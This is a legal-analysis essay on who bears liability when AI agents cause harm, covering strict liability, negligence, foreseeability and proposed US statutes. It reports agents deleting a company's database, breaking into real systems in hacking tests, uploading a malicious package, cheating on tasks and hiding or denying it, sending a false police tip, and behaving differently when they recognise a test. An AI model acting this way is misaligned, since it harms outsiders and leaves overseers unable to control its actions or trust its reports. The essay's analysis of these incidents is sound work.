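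A developer that releases a model can also point out that courts have rarely applied the doctrine to products. In *Martin v Harrington & Richardson* (1984), a federal appeals court refused to treat the sale of handguns as an ultrahazardous activity, an older name for the same category. The danger came from how people used the guns, and the seller had not used them. This defence would not help OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was running the models itself. A closer comparison is *Smith v Lockheed Propulsion Co* (1967), in which neighbours blamed vibrations from a rocket motor test for damaging their property. A California court held that test-firing such a large motor was ultrahazardous.

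| Activity | Does a high risk remain despite care? | Is the likely harm physical? | Is the activity uncommon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Uncertain; it depends on how well the developer isolates the model | Usually not | Yes |
| Testing how well it can attack software | Perhaps, if the developer reduces its tendency to refuse | Usually not, but an attack on a power station or hospital could be | Yes |
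| Releasing it | Perhaps, because the developer cannot foresee every use | Sometimes | Doubtful, once many people use it |
| An ordinary business's use of an agent | Usually not, if the business limits its permissions | Rarely | Less and less so |

The doctrine therefore fits a developer's riskiest tests better than anything an ordinary owner does. PocketOS could have removed most of the danger by keeping a powerful password away from its agent. A business that puts an agent in charge of explosives may well be strictly liable, but it would be liable for the explosives even without the agent. Porcaro would go further and might make the company hosting a model and the person using it each liable for the full amount. That would protect victims, but full liability is hard to justify for a user who asked a hosted model to do something routine.

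### Henson's revised test

Henson applies the six factors to an AI tool that many health systems use to decide which patients should get extra care. The tool favoured White patients over Black patients, and she argues that using it may well count as abnormally dangerous. She prefers strict liability because it is unclear which dangers from AI are foreseeable, which makes it hard for a claimant to prove what a careful defendant should have done.

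The tool is an awkward example of a system whose developer should pay without proof of fault, because reasonable care might have removed much of the risk. A developer could look for this bias by comparing the treatment of equally ill patients of different races. The tool is also widely used, which weighs against strict liability under the common-usage factor.

Henson would change the test by dropping the factors about common usage and location, and asking whether people can foresee an AI system's harms even when they take reasonable care. Location is easy to drop, because a model can do damage anywhere. Common usage matters more, since it helps to explain why drivers are not strictly liable. Without that factor, a court would need another way to distinguish dangerous AI from cars and from harmless AI. Henson would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous uses of AI and to injuries to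 people, land or personal property, so her version would not help most victims of the 2026 incidents either.

Henson would combine this liability with compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 American law on nuclear accidents. Under the Act, each nuclear operator must buy insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all licensed operators contribute, up to a limit. In a sufficiently serious accident, operators also give up their usual defences, so victims have to prove only that the accident caused their losses. Henson thinks a similar scheme would pay victims quickly while capping what AI companies owe, which would encourage the industry to grow.

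### Weil's charge for near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil objects to such a cap. He thinks it makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, but he wants it to make developers treat the risk of catastrophe as a threat to their own profits.

Weil objects that courts applying negligence law consider only precautions. If he runs somebody over in a large SUV, a court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Strict liability would make developers ask that kind of question before training or releasing a model, because they would pay for the harm whether or not they had followed best practice. He quotes a letter to California lawmakers in which Anthropic said that best practices in AI safety are still "the subject of original scientific research".

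As Ramakrishnan pointed out, strict liability alone gives a developer no reason to make a disaster smaller if even the smaller one would bankrupt it. In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research group, Weil agrees that existing tort law does too little to deter harm on this scale. He proposes that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a smaller accident reveals a much larger risk.

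Weil's example is an AI system that a drug company uses to run a clinical trial. The system has trouble recruiting patients honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted this. Weil calls it a near miss, because a system that deceives people to reach its goal might do something far worse if it had more power. He would make the responsible company compensate the injured patients and also pay for the risk of the disaster that did not happen.

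The amount a court would add to each near-miss judgment depends on how many near misses there are for each catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that insurers will cover at most $10 billion per case and that a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, a court could add $5 billion to each judgment, and developers would on average pay for the whole risk. If there are only ten, it would have to add $500 billion, which neither a developer nor an insurer could pay. Weil accepts that his proposal fails if near misses are rare. Near misses could be rarest with the most dangerous systems, since he also points out that a system more aware of its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. In that case he would consider requiring government approval before release, as for new drugs.

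American law creates further obstacles. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil wants to charge companies that may have been careful. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The Hugging Face break-in looks like a clear example of a near miss, since the agents were only trying to get test answers. If Hugging Face had lost $2 million, a court that kept to nine times that sum could add only $18 million. That is a small amount for OpenAI, and it is unrelated to the size of the disaster that might have happened. A legislature could create a separate charge payable to the government, but somebody would still have to estimate the chance and the cost of a catastrophe that has never occurred.

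Weil acknowledges other limits. A developer that publishes details of its model may push rivals into releasing their own models carelessly, but nobody could sue it for that. Developers might move abroad, and governments are often immune from lawsuits. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (October 2026), he proposed three changes to the law.

### The ARCH Act

A legislature could avoid the argument over the *Restatement* by declaring frontier AI abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a companion to its product liability bill, applies that label to developing, training and releasing a frontier model.

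The bill would cover a company that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model only if the company has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, a provisional figure. It would also cover companies that manage such a developer's work from day to day, but not passive investors. The model must be able to work in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and to cause catastrophic harm. The bill excludes models built for a single, well-defined task.

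Strict liability would apply only if the model caused one of these results:

- the deaths of 100 or more people;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of something else vital to the state's security, economy, health or safety;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

The Act counts deaths and injuries from a single event or those that add up over twelve months across all of one developer's models. If a developer's models caused a series of separate deaths, the first victim's family would therefore not know whether it had a claim under the Act until the hundredth person died.

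As under the product liability bill, the developer could not escape liability by blaming the model's autonomy or unexpected behaviour. It would also be liable even if it proved that it had taken care. The bill has no exception for misuse, and the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) says the law should cover, for example, a model that helps somebody develop a bioweapon. If several developers contributed to the model, a victim could recover full damages from any of them, and that developer could then seek a share from the others.

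The ARCH Act would exempt businesses that use, host, resell or build products around a model, along with ordinary users, suppliers of datasets and computing power, and universities. They would lose the exemption if they belonged to the same group as the developer and helped run its AI work. The exemption covers only claims under the Act, so a careless owner could still be liable in negligence. Developers could not use contracts to pass their liability on to customers or force victims into arbitration. Victims would have six years to sue from when they discovered the injury, or should have discovered it. The state's attorney general could also seek penalties.

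The bill makes developers of downloadable models liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes within five years of release. Its general clause on frontier models has neither limit. If a court read the narrower clause as replacing the general one, a developer that released its model for download would be better protected than one that kept its model on its own computers, even though only the second can correct or withdraw its model.

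The bill's high thresholds address the objection that most uses of AI are not abnormally dangerous. They also mean that the bill would cover almost none of the harm that AI agents have caused so far, and PocketOS and Shambaugh would receive no compensation under it.

### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, addresses more ordinary harm in her draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, released on October 7, 2026. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, she presents it as a way to hold developers accountable for harm caused by their agents. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue them.

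Trahan published it as a discussion draft, which members of Congress circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee announced a separate plan for catastrophic AI risks the same day.

The two proposals would probably treat the Hugging Face break-in differently. The ARCH Act covers companies like OpenAI, which could not exempt itself by claiming to be only a user of its own model. The act does not list testing as an abnormally dangerous activity, but a court would probably count it as part of development. OpenAI would still owe nothing under the act, because nobody died and there is no sign of $1 billion in property damage or of serious disruption to anything vital.

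The CLAIM Act looks much more promising for Hugging Face, an outside victim of a developer's agents. Liability would no longer depend on OpenAI's precautions, so nobody would have to decide whether the unused monitor would have raised the alarm in time. But Hugging Face would be little better off than under present law unless its investigation and repair costs counted as harm and the rule covered agents that a developer is testing and has not sold.

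Hugging Face might not have sued even with a clear right to compensation. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) reports that the company's head, Clément Delangue, wanted a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes but had no immediate plans to take legal action.

### Proposals to limit developers' liability

Opponents of strict liability worry about what developers would do to avoid it. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that it might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for any harm its model causes in a law firm or a clinic has a reason to offer the legal or medical service itself, because it can then control how the model is used.

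Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas objects to leaving liability rules to the states. According to the summary of his argument in *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), different rules in each state would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. The ARCH Act partly addresses the concern about smaller developers, because few small companies can afford a training run of the size it specifies. On innovation, Weil answers that liability slows developers down only when the expected harm approaches the expected benefit, and that they should slow down in that case.

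Congress may prevent states from deciding whether developers are liable without fault. In June 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft bill that would block some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Mollenkamp reports that the block concerns laws on AI development, which could well include the ARCH Act because it makes developers liable for developing models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft, reported in September, that would also override state AI laws but would impose a duty of care on AI companies. Victims might still have a claim under either approach, but a duty of care normally makes a company liable only if it was careless.

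Other proposals would protect developers. A 2025 bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, would limit their liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools. According to NBC News, her office argued that "outdated liability rules discourage innovation" and expose developers to unlimited risk even when a trained professional uses the product. The bill would not protect developers that act recklessly or commit deliberate misconduct, and it excludes self-driving vehicles. Her reasoning is sensible for a tool that suggests a diagnosis, because a doctor can reject the suggestion, but it is much weaker for an agent that acts before anyone has seen what it is about to do.

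A 2026 federal policy framework, which The Fulcrum calls "light-touch," would not hold developers responsible when other people misuse their tools. It also recommends that Congress avoid open-ended liability that could lead to excessive lawsuits. The misuse provision would not have protected OpenAI, since nobody misused its models, but the recommendation against open-ended liability is hard to reconcile with the CLAIM Act.

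MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes a compromise in some state bills, which would give companies a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability, if they follow recognised practices for managing risk. A small business would then know what it has to do more clearly than it does under current negligence law. For a frontier developer, the safe harbour would have the opposite effect to Weil's proposal, which would make the developer pay for harm that recognised practices fail to prevent.

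## Whether behaviour outside the guardrails can be foreseen

A safe harbour is useful only if somebody can say in advance what a careful company should guard against. Negligence law also depends on this, because it requires the harm to be foreseeable. The "one bite" rule requires notice of the danger, while strict liability for dangerous activities does not depend on what the particular defendant knew or could have foreseen. Negligence therefore leaves more losses with the victims when it is harder to foresee what agents do outside their guardrails.

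### The kind of harm and the way it comes about

A defendant can be liable without having foreseen the exact accident. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while an eight-year-old boy was playing there, causing an explosion that burned him severely. The House of Lords allowed his claim because it was foreseeable that a child playing with a lamp might get burned, even though the explosion was not.

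The Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Co* (1964). A worker knocked an asbestos cement cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A minute or two later, a chemical reaction that nobody knew about made the liquid erupt over a man standing nearby. A splash would have been foreseeable and might have burned him too, but the court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, and the result depends largely on how broadly a court describes the harm.

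*Hughes* supports describing the PocketOS deletion broadly, for example as the loss of data after an agent obtained a powerful password. Both the owner and the developer could have foreseen that. A narrower description that included the exact request the agent sent would excuse them both.

Foreseeability is less clear in Scott Shambaugh's case. An owner who tells an agent to write a blog can foresee that it may publish something false about somebody, since people have known for years that language models invent facts. Retaliation by the agent against a person who rejected its code was much harder to foresee at the time.

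If a court defines the harm too broadly, as "the agent did something bad", everything is foreseeable and negligence effectively becomes strict liability. But a court defines it too narrowly if it requires every detail to be foreseeable, because the first victim of each new kind of misbehaviour then always loses.

### Rates from controlled tests

The security company Gray Swan began publishing test results for AI models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that the testers repeat each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a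 shared store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

Cheating rates differ widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and its older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Owners can learn from these rates that an agent may cheat, but they can't predict what it will do next, and most cheating doesn't injure outsiders. Owners can, however, take the precaution of choosing a model that cheats less. A business that put Gemini 3.8 Flash in charge of shared files after seeing these results would find it hard to claim that it didn't expect cheating.

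Owners who rely on written instructions also have less excuse than they once did. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With no instruction against cheating, the cheating rate was 33.0%. It fell to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four models cheated more when told not to. Leaving out such instructions may well be careless, since they take almost no effort to write and the strictest version cut cheating by about three-quarters. Relying on them alone may also be careless if the agent can do serious damage.

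An owner also cannot rely on asking the agent what it did. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught all five models it tested cheating on hacking tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

Tests are poor at finding rare failures. If a model completes *n* runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of completing them all without one. A thousand runs without a failure therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 333.

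Even a known rate of harm implies different risks for an owner and a developer. Suppose an agent does serious damage in one task in 10,000. An owner who gives it 100 tasks a year has about a 1% chance of an incident that year. A developer whose customers run 100 million tasks should expect 10,000 incidents, even though it can't tell where they will happen. The developer might cite *Bolton v Stone*, in which a cricket club was not liable for an injury caused by a ball hit out of its ground, because the risk was so small. But the club was responsible for only one ground, while the developer faces the combined risk from all its customers' tasks.

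### A live experiment

Most controlled tests don't include the strangers and colleagues who message an agent when it is in use. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, a shared chat server, file storage and almost free control of their own virtual machines. Twenty AI researchers then interacted with the agents for two weeks, often trying to make them fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the same software as MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Shambaugh.

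The researchers documented eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. One agent wanted to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. Several agents reported finishing work they had not finished. In another case, libellous claims spread from agent to agent.

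The experiment was not meant to measure how often such behaviour occurs, and Shapira and colleagues note that a single example can be enough to prove a weakness. They also report failed attacks, including one in which an agent refused to help forge an email. Most of what the agents did was prompted by humans, and they rarely acted on their own initiative even when told to. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders can manipulate agents than that agents misbehave unprompted. Anyone who has connected an agent to an inbox since the study appeared could have foreseen that a stranger might give it orders and that it might obey. The study probably came too late to warn Rathbun's owner, because it appeared in February 2026, the same month as the attack on Shambaugh.

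### What Anthropic found in its own records

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked passwords or keys that the model used to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, because it assumed that a company with the same name as the fictional target was part of the exercise.

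Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had pursued their task recklessly. It had described milder forms of both faults in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Claude Fable 5, for example, had rationalised price-fixing in a business simulation. But Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed anything this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

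A claimant relying on *Hughes* would argue that Anthropic knew of the recklessness and that its severity is only a matter of degree. That is a good argument if the warning came before the incident, but the earliest of the four incidents was in January 2026, and a system card published later could not have given notice of it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left the internet connected in tests of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

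| Setting | How often models broke the rules |
|---|---|
| Gray Swan's ordinary tasks | 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model |
| Kouremetis's hacking exercises | 33.0%, or 8.5% under the strictest instructions |
| AISI's exercises with Mythos 5 and a live internet connection | 9 of 43 runs, or 21% |
| Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident | About 80% for Mythos 5 and 30% for two newer models |
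| Anthropic's first search of hacking tests that might have had internet access | 3 incidents in about 141,000 runs |

Lawyers for either side could cite one of these figures to support their case. The lowest covers all the tests in which a model might have reached the internet, but the search used to calculate it missed the fourth incident. The highest for Mythos 5 comes from a scenario that Anthropic built to reproduce the model's worst behaviour. A court should look for the rate in circumstances like those the defendant created, but often nobody will have measured it.

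Anthropic's next disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes less dramatic conduct, in which models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed a fee or an access token to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Anthropic considered the effects minimal.

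On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in a Philadelphia police tip form and claimed to have seen somebody matching the description, although the website gave no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything, enter personal data or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

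No rule in the guardrails covered this behaviour, but the ban on destructive submissions is still evidence that Anthropic had considered what its model might send to strangers.

Claude's false tip ended up in the website's spam and never reached investigators. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay also affects notice, because if another Claude model had sent a false tip in August and the police had arrested somebody, Anthropic might have argued that it had no reason to expect this.

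### Models that recognise a test

Developers cannot assume that a model will behave in use as it did in testing. Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on Anthropic's test for blackmail and similar conduct, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. But Anthropic had warned in the model's system card, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, that the model often remarked that it was being tested, and that the company did not trust such results to represent real situations. Even a reliable test for blackmail would probably not have revealed a habit of filling in forms.

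A model that recognises a test can behave better or worse than it would in real use. Upstox reports that Claude Opus 4.6 generally became more compliant when it suspected it was being tested, although Anthropic did not think this had hidden any important problem. In the simulated PyPI incident, the two newer models did harmful things only after stating that the setting was not real, so their 30% rate may overstate the danger.

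A developer can fairly point to this uncertainty when a clean test fails to predict an incident, but it has much less of an excuse when the test did show the behaviour. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, AISI found that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the testers had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks. If customers' agents later did the same, OpenAI could hardly call it unforeseeable, and the dispute would be about whether its filters were good enough.

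### Rane's foreseeability paradox

Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people are bad at predicting harmful AI behaviour, and that those who could learn to predict it have the least reason to try. People can anticipate one another because they share a biology, many basic experiences and often a culture. They are misled when they apply the same habits of thought to AI models, which developers train to sound human. With enough time and money, a developer could learn a lot about how its model tends to fail, but those findings could then be used against the developer in court.

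Rane proposes that courts presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that people should not use AI for decisions that carry a significant possibility of harm. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing a full analysis of its model's behaviour, along with independent tests on a representative range of real uses and the underlying data. This would reward developers for studying how their models behave. The second presumption is too broad, though, because it could count against using AI in medicine even where it makes fewer mistakes than doctors.

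The paradox also affects defendants who blame the user. In *Benavides v Tesla* (2025), which Rane cites, Tesla argued that the driver in a fatal crash should have been paying attention and stepped in when its Autopilot system failed. The jury put two-thirds of the responsibility on the driver and one-third on Tesla, so it was partly convinced, although Rane writes that it found the argument unconvincing. It evidently thought that a manufacturer can be careless in letting people trust a machine even when they are also careless in trusting it.

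The events of 2026 only partly fit the claim that developers have reason not to look. After its first search, Anthropic ran a wider one covering about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and published what it found. It also gave an outside evaluator, METR, access to its records and staff. A company that wanted to stay ignorant would not have done these things. But the January break-in went unnoticed in Anthropic's records until August, and the company began the wider search only after finding it.

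### Whether negligence rewards ignorance

Making people liable only for harm they could foresee may give them a reason to find out as little as possible. This is a fair criticism of the English *Animals Act*, as Lord Scott's point about novice horse-keepers showed. The American rule is only slightly stricter, because "reason to know" in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* covers what a person would infer from facts they already have and does not require them to investigate.

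In negligence law, not knowing about a risk may not excuse a defendant, because courts consider what a reasonable person in the same position would have known. They can decide that such a person would have run tests. In *Borel v Fibreboard Paper Products* (1973), a case about an insulation worker with asbestosis, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said that they had a duty to test their products. Under such a rule, an AI developer that never checked whether its agent deletes files without permission would be treated the same as one that checked and ignored the results.

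Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic in July as saying that companies test a model before release "because we don't yet know what it is capable of". This is a good reason to test, but it also means that the developer expects surprises. A chemist who doesn't know what a new compound will do keeps it in a sealed container. Isolating a test properly and reading its logs protect people against behaviour that nobody has thought of, so a developer that skips these steps can be careless even if it could not have predicted what the model would do.

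A duty to test only partly removes a developer's incentive to stay ignorant of dangers. Courts can require only reasonable tests, and the claimant still has to prove causation. A developer that finds a danger and releases the model anyway risks punitive damages on top of compensation, while one that never looked may owe only compensation. Ramakrishnan's proposal of extra damages for failing to investigate would reduce that difference.

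### Who had notice by late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the leading developers had notice that agents may destroy data, break into other people's systems and send falsehoods to strangers. OpenAI had seen forbidden internet access during its own tests in late May. Smaller companies that build products on other developers' models could have read about these dangers. This notice makes "nobody could have known" a poor defence unless the harm was of a really new kind, but it does not prove that a developer was careless.

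What a business owner should have known depends on the business. A software company that lets an agent near its live data has had a clear warning since the PocketOS deletion in April, and users were complaining before that. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, of which 622 involve destructive actions. It rates 121 as severe and about four-fifths as negligible or minor. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the tasks that went well, and an AI model sorted them, so they are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. They are better evidence of notice, because even an unproven complaint, if plausible, can alert a careful owner to the risk.

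But the published reports come from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, which programmers read. A florist who buys an automated booking assistant has probably never seen them. A court could expect the florist to know that AI systems make things up and to follow the supplier's warnings, but not to know that an agent may search for passwords.

Private users of a hosted assistant had even less notice of anything beyond false answers. But people who install OpenClaw and leave it running are likely to have heard what happened to Shambaugh, since setting it up takes some technical skill. By the autumn, an owner who set up an agent like Rathbun could no longer claim that such an attack was unheard of.

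## Who can prevent the harm, and who can pay for it

Knowing that agents sometimes delete databases is of limited use to an owner if only the hosting company can delay a deletion. Many lawyers and economists would therefore put liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented or reduced the harm at the lowest cost.

Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, turned this idea into a legal test. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence, a court decides whether a precaution would have been worth its cost. Under their test, the court decides only which party was in the best position to make that comparison and act on it. That party pays for the accident, even if it sensibly decided that the precaution cost too much.

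In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) proposes applying the principle to AI, partly to avoid arguments about whether software is a product. She cites *Brookes v Lyft* (2022), in which a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had made the driver look away from the road to answer its queries. A Florida court let the product liability claim go ahead, largely because Lyft was best placed to control the danger. Under Sharkey's approach, a court would ask whether the developer or the user of an AI system could more easily have prevented the harm. Another advantage, according to Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, is that the court would not have to trace each output of an opaque model to one person.

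The principle is harder to apply when several parties could each have prevented the harm cheaply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that if the law leaves one of them free of liability, that party will spend too little on prevention.

### What each party controlled at PocketOS

Each of the businesses involved in the deletion of PocketOS's database controlled something different.

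| Party | What it generally controls | In the PocketOS case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Training, default limits, updates | Anthropic: how readily Claude tries something destructive when it meets an obstacle |
| Developer of the product built on the model | Tools, built-in instructions, approval steps | Cursor: whether its agent could send the request without a person's approval |
| Company whose system the agent acts on | What each password allows, and whether an action is reversible | Railway: the immediate deletion of the volume |
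| Owner | Permissions, stored passwords, monitoring, backups | PocketOS: the password in an unrelated file, and the lack of a recent independent copy |
| User | The request | Someone at PocketOS, who asked for a routine job in a test system |

The password mattered most, and the companies disagree about it. Crane, PocketOS's founder, says he created it to add and remove web domains, and that he would not have stored it if he had been warned it could also delete live data. According to Abdelwahab, Railway offers four levels of access, and this password had the broadest, covering everything in the account. If Railway's design steered customers towards that level, as he has conceded, the company could have prevented the mistake by redesigning one web page, which would have been cheaper than anything its customers could have done.

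Railway could also have applied its website's 48-hour delay to requests from programs. Abdelwahab explains that customers' automated scripts had always relied on Railway carrying out such requests immediately. But Railway extended the delay to them within days of the incident, which suggests that the precaution was easy to take. The delay also protects all of Railway's customers, including those who have never thought about the danger.

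PocketOS could also have taken a cheap precaution by keeping a recent copy of its data with another company. That would have protected it against a rogue agent, a clumsy employee or a fire. Crane complains that Railway kept its backups in the same volume as the data, but he also quotes the sentence in Railway's documentation that disclosed this.

The case against Cursor depends on what it had promised. Crane quotes documentation describing guardrails that can stop an agent from destroying live systems. He also says that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a "critical bug" in a mode meant to restrict what agents do, after an agent deleted files despite being told to stop. He doesn't say that PocketOS was using this mode, so the bug is stronger evidence that Cursor knew its restrictions could fail than it is of what went wrong in April.

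Railway could probably have prevented the deletion at the lowest cost, and PocketOS could probably have done the same for the three-month gap in its records. It would make more sense to divide the loss between them than to put it all on one. But such a division can easily leave somebody out. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that an agent's provider should answer for actions outside the agent's authority, and that the platform the agent acts on should answer for careless security. The account holder would answer mainly for deliberate wrongs, such as giving fraudulent instructions or knowingly overriding a warning. PocketOS would then bear no responsibility for its stored password, and other account holders would have less reason to protect theirs.

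### Five levels of autonomy

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, proposes dividing liability by how much control the user has. It sorts agents into five levels. Users remain largely liable for agents at the bottom, which do narrow tasks under close supervision. An agent at level 5 pursues open-ended goals with little human involvement, so more of the liability falls on its developers. The brief's summary starts this shift at level 3, but its main text starts it at level 4.

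British law on self-driving vehicles is the model for this. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim, who doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless or that the vehicle was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone who would have been liable to the victim. It can sometimes also recover from a policyholder who altered the software without permission or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself.

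Interface describes this as moving liability from the user to the manufacturer. That is broadly right about the 2024 Act, but the 2018 Act does not make the manufacturer liable for anything new. An insurer that wants to recover its money from the manufacturer still has to prove a defect or carelessness. Under the 2018 Act, that dispute is between two companies that can afford lawyers, and the victim does not have to take part. The 2018 Act covers only death, injury and damage to property, whereas AI agents have mostly destroyed data and cost people money.

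Regulators must also authorise a self-driving vehicle before anyone uses it on the road, whereas nobody does this for AI agents. An agent's owner can often make it more autonomous by switching off approvals, which a passenger can't do with a car. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked the programmer Scott Shambaugh, had so much freedom because its owner didn't want to be asked for approval. If less control always meant less liability, that owner would have escaped liability by being inattentive. Interface sees this danger and would still require users to choose and oversee an agent carefully. That is sensible, but a court would then treat the agent's level of autonomy as only one of several facts in an ordinary negligence case.

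Interface hopes developers would respond by adding approval steps, since an agent under more human control would carry less liability. Some developers would probably add steps that nobody reads, so a court should not treat a click as proof of supervision.

### Human design and human influence

Shrestha's distinction between harm from human design and harm from human influence depends on the kind of system. She calls a system "automated" if it follows rules that somebody wrote, like a thermostat that turns on the cooling above a set temperature, and "autonomous" if it learns and makes its own choices. She would apply the usual rules of negligence and product liability to automated systems. When an autonomous system's own judgment causes the harm, she would have courts weigh four factors:

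- whether the manufacturer or the user could have foreseen the harm;
- what precautions each of them took;
- how long each of them had control of the system and trained it;
- what risks are customary in that industry and place.

Shrestha gives the example of an AI doctor that has worked in one hospital for twenty years and then gives a patient in a coma a fatal overdose. The manufacturer has updated the AI once, ten years before the overdose. The hospital knew the AI was giving patients drugs and could have required a human doctor to approve higher doses. Shrestha thinks a court would probably hold the hospital liable. If the overdose had happened a few weeks after delivery, the third factor would count against the manufacturer instead.

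This example depends on a machine that keeps learning from the hospital that uses it. Most of today's agents run on a model that the developer trained and that doesn't change as a particular customer uses it. PocketOS could have used Cursor's agent for years without changing Claude. The third factor fits Rathbun better, because that agent could rewrite its own personality file and its owner let it. For a hosted model, it would be more useful to ask who could still have corrected the tendency on the day of the accident, which is usually the developer.

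Shrestha accepts that weighing factors makes the outcome less certain, but argues that few cases would need it because most AI systems were automated when she wrote. Language-model agents have made that argument much weaker. Nearly every incident outside the guardrails now involves a system's own choice of method, so most cases would need the weighing she expected to be rare.

### Moving the cost afterwards

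Herbosch thinks people who never chose to deal with an AI system should be able to claim against both its developer and its owner. He would judge the owner by the care it took, and expect more care as the owner learned more about the system's limits. This standard gives developers a reason to explain those limits, but it could also encourage them to publish hundreds of pages of warnings and treat every customer as well informed. Courts would therefore have to ask whether an ordinary owner could have used the information.

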